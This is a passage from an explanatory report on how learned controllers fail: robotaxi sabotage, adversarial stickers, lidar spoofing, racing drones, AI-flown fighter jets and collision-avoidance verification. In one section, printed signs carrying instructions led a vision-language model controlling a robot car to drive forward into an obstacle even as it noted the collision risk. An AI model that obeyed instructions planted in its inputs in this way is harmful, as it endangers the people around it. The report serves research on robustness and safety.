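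In one respect, the record on roads is more worrying than the one in Go, because Waymo's flaws appeared in ordinary use, unlike KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Researchers had to train a new opponent to find the next weakness in KataGo, but Waymo's weaknesses came back when road crews closed some lanes and when it rained.

But a repaired KataGo lost most of its games to some of the new adversaries, whereas Waymo's cars met school buses thousands of times a week and usually stopped. Not all the causes were flaws in a trained network. The January violation began when a person gave a wrong answer, and the August fault involved a feature for getting out of the way that may have been partly hand-written. Waymo could also take its cars off freeways, or out of a city during a storm, while it worked on a fix.

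The Go researchers could also test a repair much better, by playing the patched program a thousand times against a new attack before anyone relied on it. Waymo also tests its fixes before release, but outsiders mostly learn whether a fix worked from bus cameras, police citations and videos of stranded cars, none of which records the encounters that went well.

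## People who deliberately interfere with driverless cars

KataGo's adversary exposed its flaws on purpose, whereas bad weather and roadworks expose a car's flaws by accident. But some people do interfere with driverless cars deliberately. They have disabled robotaxis with traffic cones, slashed their tyres and set them on fire. So it isn't literally true that nobody on the road is trying to make the car fail, as people who doubt that the Go result applies to cars often argue. Most of those who interfered, though, were trying to stop or damage the car, which is much easier than making it crash.

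### Cones, eggs and slashed tyres

In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Waymo or Cruise car would disable it. According to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), the group opposed the expansion of both services and demonstrated the trick on TikTok. The television station KION reported that its members stopped dozens of cars in two weeks, and that each car stayed where it was until a technician came. Stopping the cars took little effort. On a night described by Mission Local (2023), four cyclists met at about 9:30 pm and reached their third and last car by 10:40.

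Cones still stopped driverless cars in late 2026, the same autumn that Waymo's cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes in California. A man in Denver blocked Waymos with his Toyota, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. Cuthbertson reports in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that Waymo attributes at least 30 attacks to him since it began service in the city in September.

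That is a high rate. Waymo has just over 100 cars in Denver, and its cars average roughly 1,000 miles a week each, so they would have driven about a million miles in ten weeks. One man therefore made around 30 attacks per million miles. In the earlier example of a car that mistakes a mirror for open road, one attack per million miles was enough to double the failure rate. This man's attacks come to nearly that rate even when averaged over Waymo's whole fleet. The number of attackers isn't negligible, but a car that stops and gets covered in egg hasn't hurt anyone.

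Other attacks have been more violent. In 2024 San Francisco police arrested a woman accused of slashing the tyres of Waymo cars in 17 incidents, some while riders were inside (Futurism's *Woman Arrested for Vandalizing More than a Dozen Self-Driving Waymo Vehicles*). In July 2026 a man stood on the roof of a stopped Waymo in Los Angeles and pulled pieces off its lidar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).

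The cars' caution can also trap the people inside. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes three passengers who sat in a Waymo for six minutes while a man punched its windows. The car didn't move because he was so close, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. The car drove off once the man had stepped far enough away. Software that let the car escape sooner would also make it more likely to hit an attacker or a bystander, so Waymo can't simply remove this weakness.

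### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Some people take advantage of the cars without touching them. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop.

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had predicted that pedestrians would do something similar. His 2018 paper *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. The driver and the pedestrian both want to go first, and both would rather wait than collide, but a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more.

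A simple version shows why it matters who is driving. Let q be the chance that the car fails to stop, g the pedestrian's gain from crossing now and L the loss from being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − q) · g > q · L

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting a few seconds, a pedestrian should step out only when the chance of being hit is below about one in a million. A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian waits. A driverless car is never drunk, and its maker has strong legal reasons to program it to stop. Pedestrians who trust it can cross whenever they like. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thought this might make cities better for walking, but that slow journeys might put people off driverless cars.

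The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball expected this to be difficult while human drivers were still common. In practice, a Waymo is easy to recognize by the sensors on its roof.

The assumption that the car will always yield has proved less accurate. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. The cars also drive more assertively than before. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow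 line to get around a stopped delivery truck, and that one apparently rolled through a stop.

These are anecdotes, and they support different conclusions. A 2021 study from Munich (described in Mind Matters, 2021) found that people expected AI to cooperate but were less willing to reciprocate with AI than with other people. That supports Millard-Ball's view of human motives, but it isn't evidence from a road. A better test would compare how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and in front of ordinary cars at the same crossing.

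If people come to rely on the cars' caution when crossing, a software update that makes the cars more assertive could put pedestrians in danger. Someone who learned to step out in front of last year's Waymo might do the same in front of the updated version.

### Fooling the sensors

None of these people needed to understand neural networks. Researchers have tried more technical attacks, which could in principle make a car hit something, but most of their tests involved only part of a car.

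| Attack | What the researchers tested | Result in physical trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stickers on a stop sign, 2017 | One image classifier | Misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames |
| Altered stop and speed limit signs, 2024 | The sign displays of four production cars | Hid the sign in 6.67% of trials |
| False lidar signals, 2025 | A lidar and its detection software, on a car with a human driver | Hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time, until 20 metres away |
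| False lidar signals, 2025 | A complete research vehicle | Hit an inflatable car at about 5 km/h |
| Misleading printed signs, 2025 | A general-purpose AI model choosing commands for a small robot car | Wrong command 88–93% of the time with one model, 42–54% with another |

In the best-known experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier usually mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. But they had built the classifier, had full access to its workings and cropped each image by hand around the sign. A car's software first has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the altered signs didn't fool programs that do this, though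 Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack could.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tried three published methods, including the one from the stop sign experiment, on recent cars from four popular brands. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never did. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against systems their attacks hadn't been designed for. Three runs are too few to measure any one combination well, but 84 failures across 28 combinations make it unlikely that many of them work often. The researchers checked only whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so the two successes don't show that the car would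 have driven through a junction without stopping.

One reason for the low success rate may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if they had seen it for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to detect it and the attack works 90% of the time, the sign stays hidden on only 35% of approaches. The same memory helps someone who puts up a fake sign, because the sign needs to fool the camera only once. If it has a 10% chance of doing so each time, it succeeds on 65% of approaches.

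Lidar attacks have come closer to causing a real crash. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at the lidar on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. This hid a pedestrian from the detection software until the car was about 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. A newer type of lidar, which checks that returning pulses are its own, was harder to spoof. At 20 to 30 metres the attack succeeded only half the time, and the software missed the pedestrian about as often with no attack.

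They also attacked a complete vehicle running Autoware, a free driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but with the lasers on, it hit the car. They kept the speed to about 5 km/h to avoid damage. The test shows that a false signal can affect every stage from sensor to crash, but the vehicle was much simpler than a Waymo, which also uses cameras and radar. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists several conditions for a hidden object to lead to a collision. For example, the software must give the lidar more weight than the other sensors, and the attack must continue with few interruptions.

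Simple objects can cause similar errors. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make objects appear and disappear in a real lidar's data, then studied the effects on driving using Autoware and a simulator.

Signs can also mislead a car by giving it instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested a small robot car whose commands were chosen by AI models that interpret both pictures and text. Another robot was in the car's way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong command in 4% of trials. With a printed sign telling the car to proceed, it did so in 88% of trials when the sign was on the other robot and 93% when it was nearby. In one case, the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still concluded from the sign that it was safe.

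Both models in that experiment are now old, and neither had special training for driving. But Waymo uses a network trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, so a similar attack on its cars is conceivable. To cause a crash, the attack would also have to affect the network that plans the car's path and get past the validation layer.

### What the Go adversary had

The Go adversary could play KataGo millions of times at no risk and learn from every result. Someone attacking a real car gets far fewer attempts. Wang, Xie and colleagues couldn't do many more than three runs per combination. At five minutes each, a million runs would take nine and a half years without a break.

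Attackers who can't make many attempts on a real car can make them in a simulator. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on two publicly released driving models in simulation because trials with a real vehicle would have been expensive. Attackers need to search for a pattern because random ones usually don't work. In *Off the Rails* (2026), specially designed patches doubled the collision rates of two driving planners on one recorded drive, from 16.7% to 33.3%, while random patterns left them unchanged. But an attack that works in simulation may fail against a real car because the simulator is inaccurate or the car uses a different network.

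An attacker's biggest handicap is usually not having a copy of the car's software. Eykholt and colleagues thought an attacker could make an approximate copy by reverse-engineering the vehicle. Seven years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote that nobody had an effective general way to do this for commercial sign recognition, so they designed their attacks on substitute models. Burbano and colleagues could practise on the same model that controlled their robot, and their attacks worked much more often. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that a car built around a widely available model would be easier to attack.

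A leaked copy of a company's driving network would help an attacker in the same way, especially with a good simulator. The attacker would still need to reproduce the sensor data that the network takes as input and the other software that checks its decisions. The company could also change the network, though as with KataGo, that might stop one attack but not the next.

An attacker on the road also risks arrest and injury. Waymo's cameras recorded the woman accused of slashing tyres, and anyone who stands in front of a car to make it crash may be hit. Using lasers or signs reduces the physical danger but not the legal risk, though that risk may be small for minor interference. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that Denver's prosecutors initially declined to charge the man with the eggs because he had caused no damage, but were later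 collecting evidence of possible damage.

Someone who only wants to hurt a car's passengers doesn't need these methods, because a rock can hurt them whether or not the car has a human driver. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers might instead want to damage the reputation of driverless cars by making the technology itself fail. One successful method might work on thousands of cars, as the cone did. But the companies can look for such methods first, and they already have the real software, good simulators and permission to test.

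### Crashes caused by interference

Sato and colleagues' attack caused a collision, but only with an inflatable car on a private road. The cones left cars stranded and the eggs left them dirty, but neither campaign is known to have caused a collision. If a false sign or laser signal caused a crash on a public road, it might be hard to recognize as an attack, because it could look like an ordinary sensing error and the attacker could remove the evidence.

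Waymo's overall crash record includes any crash in which sabotage made one of its cars hit something, so it limits how much harm such attacks can have done to its service. Even if sabotage had caused all of Waymo's roughly three serious crashes, that would be only about one per 90 million miles. But the attackers Waymo has met so far mostly had cones, eggs and knives, so the record is little evidence of what someone with a stolen copy of the software could do.

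## Racing drones and fighter jets flown by learned controllers

In a drone race or a dogfight, as in Go, the controller faces an opponent trying to beat it. Engineers have trained controllers for both in simulation and then flown them on real aircraft. A racing drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022, and eight of its ten defeats involved a collision. AI agents have flown fighter jets since December 2022, with a pilot on board who could take over. Skill learned in a simulated contest can evidently carry over to a real aircraft, but these flights total far too few hours to show how often such a controller would fail on its own.

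### How Swift learned to race

Drone racing pilots wear goggles that show the view from their drone's camera as they steer it through a series of gates. The small four-rotor drones can exceed 100 km/h. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a controller called Swift to race on a course with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The first drone to complete three laps won the race.

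Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from a camera and a motion sensor. This estimate drifts, so the system corrects it using the corners of the gates, which a neural network finds in the camera image. The policy, a separate and very small network, receives 31 numbers that encode the estimate, the position of the next gate's corners and the policy's previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, which ordinary flight software turns into motor commands.

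The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. After each small step, it collected a reward of

λ · (d₀ − d₁) + view + smoothness − crash

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, and λ is a constant. The view term rewards pointing the camera at the gate, which makes the position estimate more accurate. The smoothness term favours gentle commands. A crash subtracts five points and ends the attempt. The main training run of 100 million steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

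None of these terms involves an opponent. Swift practised on an empty track, so it didn't learn by self-play as KataGo did, and in a race it ignores the other drone.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

A policy trained only in the simulator flew poorly on a real drone. The simulator doesn't exactly reproduce how air pushes the drone around, and the drone's estimate of its position is noisy, especially when fast flight blurs the camera image.

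Kaufmann and colleagues narrowed this simulation gap with about 50 seconds of real flight. The policy flew the drone three times, for several laps each, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. The team then compared the true positions with Swift's estimates, and the real accelerations with the simulated ones. The errors in the estimates looked random, so the team used a statistical model to generate similar ones. The errors in the accelerations were largely repeatable, so the simulator corrected each acceleration using the five most similar moments in the recordings. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. If the real drone slid wide in a certain turn, for example, the simulated drone now did too, and the policy could learn to turn earlier.

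The team checked how much this mattered by testing Swift's policy and three other controllers in increasingly realistic simulators. The others were a policy trained without the corrections, a policy trained with random variations in the physics and sensor readings, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simple physics and perfect information, all four completed the course, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, none of the other three completed a single lap, while Swift's policy completed the course with only slightly slower laps.

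That comparison favours Swift, because only Swift had learned from real flights. The rivals got further round the track when the team gave them the same model of the sensor errors, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably. The conventional controller's failure shows that controllers that aren't learned can also fail when the world differs from their designers' model of it.

Repeating the correction with new flight data changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. But the corrections describe one drone on one track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception system can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for example because the lighting has changed.

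### Fifteen wins and ten losses

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Overall it won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79% for its chance of winning a race. Swift clearly raced at the champions' level, but 25 races are too few to show that it was better.

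Swift collided with its opponent in four of its ten defeats and hit a gate in another four. It lost the other two because it was slower. So its weakness was crashing, although the opposing pilots may have caused some of the collisions between drones.

Part of the problem was that Swift's designers rewarded speed, whereas the aim in a race is to finish first. Human pilots with a comfortable lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flies for the fastest expected time, so it may take too much risk when it is ahead and too little when it is behind. This mismatch is much milder than the one that sent the CoastRunners boat round in circles, because flying fast usually wins races.

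Swift had some physical advantages too. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220. It also had a motion sensor, whereas the pilots couldn't feel their drones move. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

The champions had a week to practise on the track. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed version of KataGo, but nobody did the same to make Swift crash, so the races measure how well Swift did against strong pilots who were trying to fly fast. An adversary might do better by getting in Swift's way, since Swift doesn't try to avoid other drones.

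### A championship without motion capture

Swift's designers could measure their own track with motion-capture cameras, but the organisers of an April 2025 championship in Abu Dhabi allowed no external positioning system and no precise measurement of the track. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and a race was two laps of an 11-gate track.

The team from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial for AI drones and the knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system. Its policy has three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Team member Guido de Croon explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the team trained the policy in a simplified physics simulator without images.

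The team couldn't correct the simulator with exact measurements from the track, so it changed the simulated drone's properties from one attempt to the next, a technique called domain randomization. For most of its policies, it varied motor strength, air drag and similar quantities by 40% or 50%. A policy that has to fly thousands of slightly different drones can't depend on the quirks of any one. The Tartu researchers used the same idea when they varied the steering of their simulated cars.

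Policies that trained with more variation tended to be slower. The team named each policy after its best time in seconds. M16, the fastest, trained with less variation in some of the drone's properties, while the cautious M23 trained with more variation in nearly all of them. On M16's best lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from those in the standard simulation by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control.

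In the knockout tournament, the Delft drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The best human time in the listed heats was 19.14. But speed didn't decide every heat, because both humans and machines often failed to complete the course at these speeds. None of the Delft drone's three human opponents recorded a finishing time, and the Delft drone won the final without recording one itself. Two other AI drones recorded no time in heats they lost to people.

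### Why the drones crashed

M23, the most reliable policy, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). Most of the five failures came from hardware problems or from work still in development. A successful flight took a little over 20 seconds, so the policy failed about once every three or four minutes over roughly 17 minutes of racing. That failure rate would be far too high for an airliner, but the drone was flying through narrow gates at the limit of its abilities.

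M17 won the time trial but crashed in two of its seven flights. Both crashes began when hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Its readings became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of where it was. The problem was worst in a manoeuvre where the drone flew through an upper gate and immediately dived back through the gate below.

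Bahnam and colleagues fixed this by having the drone's software predict the acceleration from the motor speeds and compare it with the sensor's reading. If the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared, the software uses the prediction and gives more weight to the camera. M17 completed all three of its flights with this fix. Three flights are too few to show that the problem is rare, since a policy that crashed on 60% of its flights would still have about a 6% chance of completing three in a row.

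The camera cable caused other crashes because it bent during hard acceleration, touched other parts and picked up electrical interference. In ten recorded flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in each. Two of those flights crashed, one after the camera failed completely and the other after the drone had flown more than 25 metres without a usable image. Another drone finished its two laps with half its images corrupted, because its software rejects gate corners that don't fit the drone's estimated position.

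The team also flew each policy 100 times in a simulator with 30% variation in the drone's properties. About 90% of these flights succeeded, and their times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates matched less closely, because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce the errors in position estimates that caused some real crashes.

The same problem could arise with cars and larger aircraft. Lap time depends mostly on physics that the simulator models well, but crashes can begin with a loose cable or an overloaded sensor that nobody thought to simulate. If a simulator accurately predicts a controller's average performance in the air, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will predict how often the controller fails.

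### The 2026 championships

People did better when the championship returned to Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The world champion, Minchan Kim, beat an AI drone from TII Racing, a team at a research institute in the city, by five races to four. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the AI drone lead in the early races, flew clean lines behind it, and benefited when it crashed. In the deciding race, the AI drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi of TII said that Kim could continue after a fall but the team's drone could not. She also said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that disturbances from a nearby drone can make the AI lose control.

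The AI drone was fast. MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that TII set the championship's fastest lap, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832. Kim's win is another example of an AI performing well on average but occasionally failing in ways an opponent can exploit. Unlike KataGo's adversary, though, Kim had to fly very well to benefit.

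It isn't clear that TII's drone had a learned policy. *On Your Own*, a 2025 paper by Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues at the institute, describes an earlier racing drone that used neural networks only to find the gates. A conventional method called model predictive control flew the drone by repeatedly calculating which commands would keep it closest to a planned path over the next short stretch. TII may have changed its controller by January, but if it hadn't, the final provides little evidence about the reliability of learned policies.

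Conventional methods have mostly been slower. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a planning system, used by another team that reached the podium in 2025, whose top speed in the main event was 43.2 km/h. The Delft drone reached about 102 km/h. Other researchers want to skip the separate position estimate and go straight from images to motor commands, but *SkyDreamer* (2025) noted that, as of October 2025, no such method had combined champion-level flying with full transfer from simulation and onboard processing.

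Racing against other drones causes problems whatever the control method. In 2025 the Delft drone came third in a four-drone race because it had no way to avoid the others and flew into one it was lapping. In January 2026, two drones in a four-drone race clipped the gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course, so only one finished. The Delft team did win that year's main multi-drone title.

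Racing on an unfamiliar course is harder still. In the 2026 AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the defence company Anduril, teams didn't know in advance exactly where the gates would be. About 3,000 teams entered, and 15 reached a semi-final in California, where each had four identical drones. In Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech competitor recalled that one drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it cautiously. The team finished ninth but had only two working drones left.

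### A simulated dogfight

Learned controllers for fighter jets also moved from simulated contests to real flight. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another in close combat with guns. An agent that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning won the contest, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

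The simulation made the agent's task easier by giving it perfect information about both aircraft. A real fighter has to find its opponent with sensors, whose readings can be late or wrong.

The agent also often attacked head-on, flying almost straight at the pilot and firing as the two aircraft closed. Air Force rules bar such attacks in training flights because the aircraft could collide. A collision in a simulator only means a restart, so the agent had much less reason to avoid one than a person in a real aircraft would. Pilots who trained under those rules also had little chance to practise defending against head-on attacks.

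The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence of skill in that simulation, but five fights is a small sample. An agent that beat this pilot 55% of the time would win five fights in a row about once in 20 attempts. The pilot also had only those five fights to look for a weakness, whereas KataGo's adversary could play as many games as its trainers were willing to pay for.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

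AI agents first flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the agents off, and the aircraft limited what the agents could make it do. DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights, but it did find some differences from the simulations, which it said were to be expected. Its announcement didn't include measurements of those differences, so they can't be compared with the gaps the drone teams recorded.

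In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but didn't say who won. It described the AI agents as using machine learning.

By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Frequent changes are sensible when developing an experimental system, but, as with updates to a car's software, they mean that the flights can't be counted as one long test of a single controller.

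The X-62A has since started to use real sensor data. In April 2026, an AI agent flying it completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). The agent tracked the T-38 using data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, so this agent lacked some of the help that the AlphaDogfight agents had received. Engineers also evaluated safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators.

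### F-16s and Gripens

The X-62A is unique, but the VENOM programme has converted several standard F-16s. Stassis of *Military Times* reports that these jets began flying in June 2026 so engineers could check the new equipment, and that an AI agent took control about a month later. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion did not change the jet's core software. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI will perform in real warfare and how far people can trust it.

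The Swedish company Saab has also flown AI agents on its Gripen E fighter. The first was Centaur, made by the defence company Helsing. Saab (2025) announced three flights, beginning on 28 May that year, in which Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The flights were exercises in combat beyond visual range, where the pilots are too far apart to see each other.

On the third flight, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot in the AI-controlled aircraft was ready to take over. According to GovConExec, the trials also covered situations in which the mission changed or Centaur lacked essential data. They therefore went beyond AlphaDogfight, which gave the AI perfect information.

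In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had flown agents of its own. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents train over millions of simulated flight hours, with their actions evaluated against set objectives. Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

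Companies and armed forces call many kinds of software "AI agents", so the name doesn't mean that a controller learned its behaviour. The table separates the agents whose makers have described some form of training from those that the reports only call AI.

| Agent | Aircraft | Flying or fighting reported | Evidence that it learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron Systems, 2020 | Simulated F-16 | 5 fights with a human pilot | Reinforcement learning |
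| X-62A dogfights, 2022–23 | Modified F-16 | 21 flights | Machine learning |
| Centaur, 2025 | Gripen E | 3 flights in the first announcement | Reinforcement learning |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Modified F-16 | 27 intercepts in 8 flights | Training not described |
| VENOM, from July 2026 | F-16 | No flight count | Training not described |
| Saab's own agents, 2026 | Gripen E | No flight count | Training in simulation, by "various AI techniques" |

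### What a supervised flight measures

A flight with a safety pilot, like a drive in a supervised Tesla, tests the software and the human together. A count of interventions helps but needs interpretation, because a cautious pilot may take over when the agent was about to recover, and the agent may come close to a limit several times without the pilot ever taking over.

The test flights also add up to very few hours. Suppose each of the X-62A's eight flights in April lasted two hours, and the same software flew all of them without a dangerous mistake. Those sixteen hours would show, with 95% confidence, only that such mistakes happen less than once in about five hours. The design target for a catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour. Military test aircraft don't have to meet that target, but an agent that had to fly without a pilot for years would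 need far more evidence than eight flights provide.

Simulated hours can't simply make up the difference. According to GovConExec, Helsing says on its website that Centaur accumulated more than 500,000 flight hours in training to match human performance. Even if one fixed version had flown all those hours in simulation without a failure, they would only support a claim of no more than about one failure per 167,000 hours. But the policy changed throughout training as it learned from its mistakes. The Delft drones also show why a failure rate measured in a simulator may not hold in real flight.

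These flights also didn't test the worst case the way the Go experiments did. The T-38 was a target, and the reports don't describe anyone training an opponent to exploit the agent. Such a test would be especially important for a fighter, because a wartime enemy has a strong motive to find a flaw and the means to look for one. An enemy who captured or stole a copy of the agent could practise against it in simulation, but would face the same difficulties as someone attacking a car with a leaked copy of its network.

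### A controller with no opponent

Unlike racing drones and fighter jets, the internet balloons flown by Loon, a sister company of Google, had no opponent. A balloon could only rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, and its controller had to keep it within 50 km of a chosen place. Loon's earlier controller did this with hand-written rules.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2020 that they had replaced it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They trained the policy in simulated flights through past winds, and added random variations because the wind records are incomplete and often wrong. Much like the Delft team's varied drones, these variations trained the policy to work without knowing exactly what the air would do.

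The researchers then compared the two controllers in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean. The learned controller kept its balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the earlier one, so its balloons spent a quarter less time out of range.

This task depends mostly on average performance. Winds can be difficult, but they don't adapt to a controller's weaknesses, and a balloon that drifts away usually causes a temporary poor connection rather than a crash. Loon could therefore let the controller make mistakes in real use and count them, which a fighter programme can't safely do. One balloon aloft for the whole experiment would have flown for 936 hours. If nothing dangerous happened, those hours alone would support a rate of less than one dangerous failure in about 312 hours. That is roughly 60 times better than the bound from the X-62A's eight flights, but still far short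 of the standard for passenger aircraft.

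## Aircraft collision avoidance: proof and certification

No fleet can fly enough hours to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so aviation authorities need other evidence that a system is safe. For a learned controller, the strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that no input can make it do something dangerous. Researchers have pursued such proofs most persistently for a set of small neural networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. They have proved that many individual advisories are sensible, but have also found simulated encounters in which an aircraft that follows every advisory still nearly collides.

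### From a large table to 45 small networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to replace the equipment that large airliners carry today. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

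The designers calculated the advisories in advance. A program worked backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter, scored each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version about 180 times smaller exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

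*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) reports that a neural network can approximate the table in a thousandth of the space. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

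These networks learned by copying a table, not by self-play, so engineers can check their output against a correct answer at every entry. The table stores no answers between entries, and a network could behave unexpectedly there. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out such behavior.

The 45 networks were an early research prototype, and there is no public record of any aircraft using them in service. The collisions described below all happened in simulation.

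### A proof about every input

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how. Let x be how fast an intruder is approaching, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the network calculate

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = 0.25 + a − b

Here y is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for turning. The network chooses the advice with the lowest score, so it advises a turn whenever y is positive. Suppose the intruder is so close that "clear of conflict" would be wrong at any speed. The verifier then has to show that y is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Testing a million values of x wouldn't prove this, because the values between them would remain untested.

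The verifier can start with ranges. The value of a lies between 0 and 1 and that of b between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.25 and 1.25. That isn't a proof, because the range includes negative numbers. But it is too pessimistic, since y could only reach −0.25 if a were 0 while b was 0.5, and no single x produces both. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to which units are "on", meaning above zero:

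- If x is at most 0, both units are off and y is 0.25.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, only a is on and y is 0.25 + x, which is more than 0.25.
- If x is above 0.5, both are on and y is 0.25 + x − (x − 0.5), or 0.75.

The remaining combination, with b on and a off, is impossible because x would have to be both above 0.5 and below 0. So y never falls below 0.25, and the network never gives the forbidden advisory. If the constant were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the first case would make y negative, and the verifier would report an input such as x = −0.4 as a counterexample.

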